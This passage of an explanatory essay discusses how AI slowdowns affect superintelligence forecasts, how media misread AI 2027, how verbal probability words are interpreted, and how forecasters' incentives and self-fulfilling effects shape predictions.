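The first of these measures is Anthropic's own. The estimate of two or three days is small compared with the six-week pause because researchers can keep improving their algorithms while they wait, which benefits the later run, and the company keeps using the models it already has. A wait that applies to every new model has a larger effect, because it lengthens each cycle in which better AI helps build the next AI.

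These delays matter less for a later deadline because the curve is usually flatter there. If the probability is rising by one point a month at the end of 2029, a five-month delay lowers the forecast for that date by five points, and Anthropic's pause lowers it by a tenth of a point.

Evidence of rapid progress also makes a slowdown more likely, so the same report can both raise and lower the probability of superintelligence by a given date. Suppose that before METR's report, a forecaster gave superintelligence by 2029 a 30% chance without a slowdown and 6% with one, and gave a slowdown a 10% chance. The overall probability was then about 28%. If the report raises the first two figures to 50% and 10%, and the chance of a slowdown to 35%, the overall probability becomes 36%. It has risen by about eight points, while the forecast that assumes no slowdown has risen by 20. Lifland and colleagues'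 November forecast assumed no slowdown, but they published it with a call for an industry-wide pause, so they hoped that assumption would turn out to be wrong.

A slowdown also changes what forecasters should conclude when a milestone doesn't arrive. In the example with a high or a low hazard, a normal year without superintelligence cuts the probability of the high hazard from 50% to 38%. If development stops for half of that year, the year is weaker evidence against the high hazard, and the probability falls only to 44%. A delay of two or three days makes no visible difference to this calculation, so if 2027 ends without a SAR, forecasters who expected one won't be able to attribute its absence to Anthropic's pause.

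## How should these probabilities be stated to the public and to decision-makers?

Shortly after Daniel Kokotajlo's group published a new model with later dates than *AI 2027*, The Guardian ran the January 2026 headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Daily Mirror offered to reveal "exactly how long is left". In Romania, Antena 3's headline was *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* (roughly, "The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon").

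The AI Futures Project replied by listing errors in the coverage. Some newspapers had implied that the group was confident AI would reach a particular milestone in 2027, when the group had only called 2027 the most likely year. Several had compared that year with a different kind of figure. The Independent, for example, gave 2034 as the revised prediction for superintelligence. That date was the default result on the group's website, which came from running the new model with each of Eli Lifland's inputs set to its median.

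Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's about three and a half years later, from 2031 to the start of 2035. Both changes are much smaller than the seven years a reader would infer from comparing 2034 with the 2027 in the title.

### Why people misread *AI 2027*

The journalists were only partly to blame. The Independent called 2027 the most likely year, and judging by the Romanian version of its article, so did The Guardian. The AI Futures Project admits that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that they were depicting "one of many possible futures", but they did not add the note explaining that 2027 was a mode until November.

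The format made things worse. The title is a year, the story proceeds month by month, and the introduction describes it as a best guess aimed at "predictive accuracy". One critic said the work spread because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous.

Writing *AI 2027* as a story has a good defence. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the group saw no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. A story has to put each event in some month, and people could grade this one later only because it did. But *AI 2027* could have kept the story and stated the odds in one line next to the title, using Scott Alexander's description of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

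The misreading affected what people believed. In *The Good News*, the blogger Twyman describes believing that October 2027 would be the turning point for humanity, then deciding that the group had "quietly revised" its forecast and that there was less to worry about. When the group published *AI 2040*, a scenario built around an international deal to avoid a race to superintelligence, Twyman took the year in the title to mean a further delay of 13 years.

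Lovely, in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian translation of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI effectively disproved. Even a forecast that really had promised AGI in 2027 could not have failed by then.

The group's November 2026 update may cause the same problem. Lifland and colleagues subtitled it "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but the text gives a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. If 2027 passes without TED-AI, newspapers could report a second retreat, even though the update's own probabilities imply a substantial chance of that outcome.

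Cautious headlines, by contrast, are too vague to show how likely superintelligence is. According to the headline of Croxton's (2026) Defense One article, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which is true whether the chance is 1% or 90%. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* gives the AI Futures Project's estimate as "within the next 1 to 10 years", with no probability.

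### What people hear in "likely"

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's clarification suggested adopting "words of estimative probability", the fixed vocabulary that intelligence analysts use. Several bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), have such scales. The table compares two of these scales, as listed in Teigen's *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022), with what people typically take the words to mean. The typical reading of "likely" also comes from Teigen, and those of the other phrases come from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which pools several older studies.

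| Phrase | IPCC | NATO | Typical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (NATO: "highly likely") | 90–100% | Over 90% | 85% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 60–90% | About 70% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–40% | 20% |
| Very unlikely (NATO: "highly unlikely") | 0–10% | Under 10% | 12% |

People typically read the strongest phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than either official range allows. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes the same tendency in studies of the IPCC's scale, where people underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. The scales also differ. American intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for 5% to 20%, so an analyst can describe a 15% chance that way in an intelligence report but not in an IPCC report.

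Average interpretations of probability words hide how much individuals differ. One person may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. The range is wider for "possible", which people use and interpret to mean anything from 17% to 89%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). People also assign higher numbers to the same word when the event is common, and the severity of the consequences can change their interpretation too. Superintelligence would be both unprecedented and extremely serious, so nobody can safely assume that people will interpret "unlikely" as they do in weather forecasts.

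Publishing a scale doesn't help much if readers have to look it up. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. They measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, if someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, that range and the official 5% to 20% would share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, for a score of 53%.

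People scored 32% on average when they saw only the words, and 66% when the numbers followed the words in brackets. Putting the numbers in a linked table or a pop-up did not improve scores substantially. In an earlier experiment with IPCC sentences, participants clicked the link to the table only one time in eight.

The choice of words also matters because, as Teigen points out, "possible" draws attention to the event happening and "doubtful" to its not happening. A forecaster who gives superintelligence by 2029 a 30% chance could truthfully write "there is a real chance" or "it is unlikely", but the two phrases would leave readers with opposite impressions.

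The main objection to numbers is that they make an estimate look like a measurement. People do tend to see a speaker who gives numbers as more expert. Some psychologists therefore recommend matching the precision of an estimate to what is known, so a forecaster could give superintelligence "about a 30% chance" but not a 32% chance. This seems better than going back to words. When Lifland and colleagues write that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will "likely" arrive in 2027, a typical reader will think of 70%, but an author who gives it 55% could have used the same word.

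A standard vocabulary would not have prevented the misreading of *AI 2027*, though, because its title had no probability word. Numbers can also mislead if people mistake what they refer to, as when the Forecasting Research Institute announced its panel's expected share of votes as if it were a probability.

### A range of opinions and a model's output

The range "35% to 65%" runs from the lowest to the highest probability given by a few colleagues. It looks like a confidence interval, but nobody has claimed that the "true" probability lies inside it with 95% confidence. METR's range for how much Anthropic had sped up, 1.5 to 2.8 times, is a confidence interval. It reflects noise in the data around a quantity that has a true value, and more data of the same kind would normally narrow it. Adding another author's opinion to the 35% to 65% range could only widen it. The range also understates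 how much forecasters in general disagree, because these colleagues share an office, a model and much of their evidence.

To use the range in a decision, someone has to turn it into one number. If the authors' figures are spread evenly and the reader trusts each author equally, that number is 50%. A reader who also gives weight to outsiders such as Ege Erdil will get a lower number. Printing each author's probability next to their name would be clearer, because readers could see whether five people are near 60% and one is at 35%, or the reverse.

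Forecasters often don't believe their model's output, so it should be labeled separately from their own estimates. In January 2026, Lifland's all-things-considered median for an automated coder was about a year and a half later than his model's, to allow for unknown obstacles, but his median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's. A reader who mistook the model's dates for his opinion would have thought he expected the takeoff from one to the other to last about three years longer than he did.

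Showing the model's probability separately from Lifland's adjusted one also lets readers who disagree with him about unknown obstacles apply their own correction to the model's figure. They couldn't do this if the only published figure already included his correction.

### Rewriting "Superintelligence is arriving"

In November 2026 Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, wrote on social media that "Superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* also quotes him describing a system "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field" and saying that people's actions over the next year will matter greatly, but he gives no date or probability that anyone could check.

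Here is the kind of statement a forecaster could make instead. The numbers are invented and are not Wang's.

> If nobody deliberately slows AI development, the chance that superintelligence exists is about 15% by the end of 2027, 35% by the end of 2029 and 60% by the end of 2035. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, whether or not its makers have released it. If we allow for a possible slowdown, the chance by the end of 2029 is about 25%. The main reason to expect superintelligence soon is that AI is already speeding up AI research. The main reasons for doubt are that AI does worse at research that needs judgement, and that a shortage of chips may limit the gains. We last revised this forecast on 5 December 2026, when we raised the no-slowdown figure for 2029 from 25% to 35% because of METR's report on Anthropic. We will raise that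 figure to about 50% if the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are rising by 30 points a year in mid-2027, and lower it to about 25% if they are still rising by about 15.

The 25% estimate that allows for a slowdown assumes a one in three chance that one happens, and that it would cut the probability to 6%. The planned revisions can also be checked against today's 35%. If the only two outcomes are a rise to 50% after fast progress and a fall to 25% after slower progress, they average 35% only when the forecaster gives fast progress a 40% chance (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 25%). A forecaster who thinks fast progress is more likely than that should already be above 35%.

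An editor will cut most of a forecast statement, but the shortened version has to keep the event, the date, the probability and the condition, as in "a one in three chance of superintelligence by the end of 2029 if nobody slows AI down".

Scott Alexander wrote the forecast in Astral Codex Ten after someone misinterpreted his beliefs. It is close to the full version, but "by 2027" is ambiguous.

Revising forecasts publicly on a schedule also helps, because it makes a change hard to report as "quiet". In April 2026 the AI Futures Project said it was tentatively planning quarterly updates, under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

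### Planning without agreement on the odds

RAND advises officials to spend less effort on the exact probability. Sarma and colleagues compare superintelligence-like scenarios to a war over Taiwan, which military planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. They want agencies to write contingency plans for AGI arriving soon and to name observable events that would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

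They also think different policies should respond to different evidence. Security measures should be based on what AI can demonstrably do, even before release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait until AI measurably affects jobs, but governments need to build the means of delivering it years ahead. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts are.

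Whether the odds matter for a decision depends on what it costs to act. If a measure costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* should superintelligence arrive before the deadline, it is worth taking when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose an official is considering two measures, with a deadline at the end of 2028 and invented figures.

| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented if superintelligence arrives | Worth it above | At 10% | At 40% |
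|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert evaluators and an emergency plan | $1 billion | $50 billion | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| A two-year halt to large training runs | $200 billion | $1 trillion | 20% | No | Yes |

Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 10% or 40% can hire the evaluators without settling the argument, but they need to settle it before deciding on the halt. The halt would cost $200 billion, and its expected benefit is $100 billion at 10% and $400 billion at 40%.

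Something similar happened when Erdil and Kokotajlo met in November. Patel reports that they did not consider 20% and over 50% hugely different, and agreed that society needs a workable plan in either case. But by the table's figures, Erdil's 20% is exactly at the threshold for a halt, while Kokotajlo's probability is far above it. They could therefore agree that a plan is necessary and still disagree about whether it should include a halt.

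The threshold also depends on how well the measure works. If half the training moved abroad and the halt prevented only half the loss, the halt would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 40%. Someone who believes human extinction is at stake may set *L* so high that almost any probability justifies almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues warn against this because excessive caution does real harm that is hard to see. For instance, badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones, or prevent research without anyone knowing what was lost.

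An official who puts the chance at 10% could still establish the legal power and technical means to order a halt quickly, and reconsider if one of RAND's triggers occurs. This is probably the most useful part of the advice, because it replaces a large irreversible choice with a small one now and a better-informed one later. *Quickly, There's No Time* gives a good test for any such plan, which is that it should work whether or not superintelligence comes in 2027.

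Sarma and colleagues are wary of triggers that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single achievement changed policy much. People also argue about whether a threshold has been crossed. By late 2026, agents could often complete very large software projects if a computer could check the result, but they were much weaker on other work. Officials could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the first trigger had occurred. As for the second trigger, Claude was already doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work in August. If the people who expect a fast takeoff are right, a government that starts drafting its response only when that share reaches half may have a few months left.

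### Forecasters with something to gain

Wang works for a company that sells AI, which is a reason to discount his claim, though he also used the post to call for the industry to change course. The size of the discount depends on how likely he would have been to write it anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive would announce superintelligence with a 90% chance if it were close and a 60% chance if it weren't. Someone who previously thought there was a 30% chance that it was close should then move to

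0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39%.

If the chance of the announcement when superintelligence isn't close were only 10%, the same words would move them to 79%.

Others have interests in this debate too. The AI Futures Project published its November forecast alongside a call to pause AI development, and a shorter timeline makes that call more urgent. Its defence is that people who believe such a forecast would want a pause, and that it also published later dates when its model produced them, which gave its critics an easy headline. Among those who declared the pessimists wrong, Lovely notes that Krishnan and David Sacks, Trump's main AI adviser, both came from technology investing.

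Companies with an interest in the results can also influence the evidence behind forecasts. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks that forecasters use most, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking. Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasting institutions should be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. That is becoming harder, as their own paper shows. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, with people directing and checking the work.

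A forecast should come with a line about who paid for it and what its author stands to gain. Disclosure wouldn't remove the bias these interests create, and it wouldn't help with errors that arise because forecasters and people at AI companies share social circles.

### Can a forecast speed up the race?

Predictions of early superintelligence attract money and talented people to AI, and they may convince governments that a rival is about to win. According to Antena 3, the American vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in an interview while discussing an AI arms race with China. *AI 2027* describes its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation", but readers can still take it as a reason to hurry.

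Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law as a precedent. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was growing at a steady rate, and the industry then planned around that rate. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that fell behind that rate expected to lose to its competitors.

One reply is that the companies were already racing. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* that Sam Altman was openly aiming for superintelligence. An outside group's forecast probably adds little to what those companies believe, but the public and governments can learn things from it that would otherwise stay inside the industry.

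Forecasts can also slow AI development. People who act on a warning can prevent what it predicts, which is what Lifland and colleagues hoped for in November. Even Moore's Law is partly a favourable example, since a shared expectation helped companies and governments coordinate their plans. A shared expectation about superintelligence could do the same for safety research or a treaty. Forecasts reached both a White House that wanted to win an AI race and people who wanted to stop one, and nobody has measured whether they do more to speed up development or to slow it down.

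A forecaster who knows the forecast will have an effect can allow for it. Suppose superintelligence by the end of 2029 would have a 25% chance if nobody published a forecast, and that every 10 percentage points in a published forecast add two points to the real chance by encouraging investment. A published probability *p* is then accurate only if

*p* = 25% + 0.2*p*,

which gives 31%. If publication led to precautions instead, the sign would change and the answer would be 21%. A forecaster who can't tell which will happen should be less sure of the number, but has no obvious reason to move it in either direction.

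A forecast is somewhat less likely to encourage a race if it states the condition it depends on. A government told that "superintelligence will arrive in 2027" has little to do except try to build it first. If the government is told instead that "superintelligence has an even chance of arriving by 2027 if nobody slows down," it can see that people can choose the pace, and the forecast won't be wrong if they choose to slow down.
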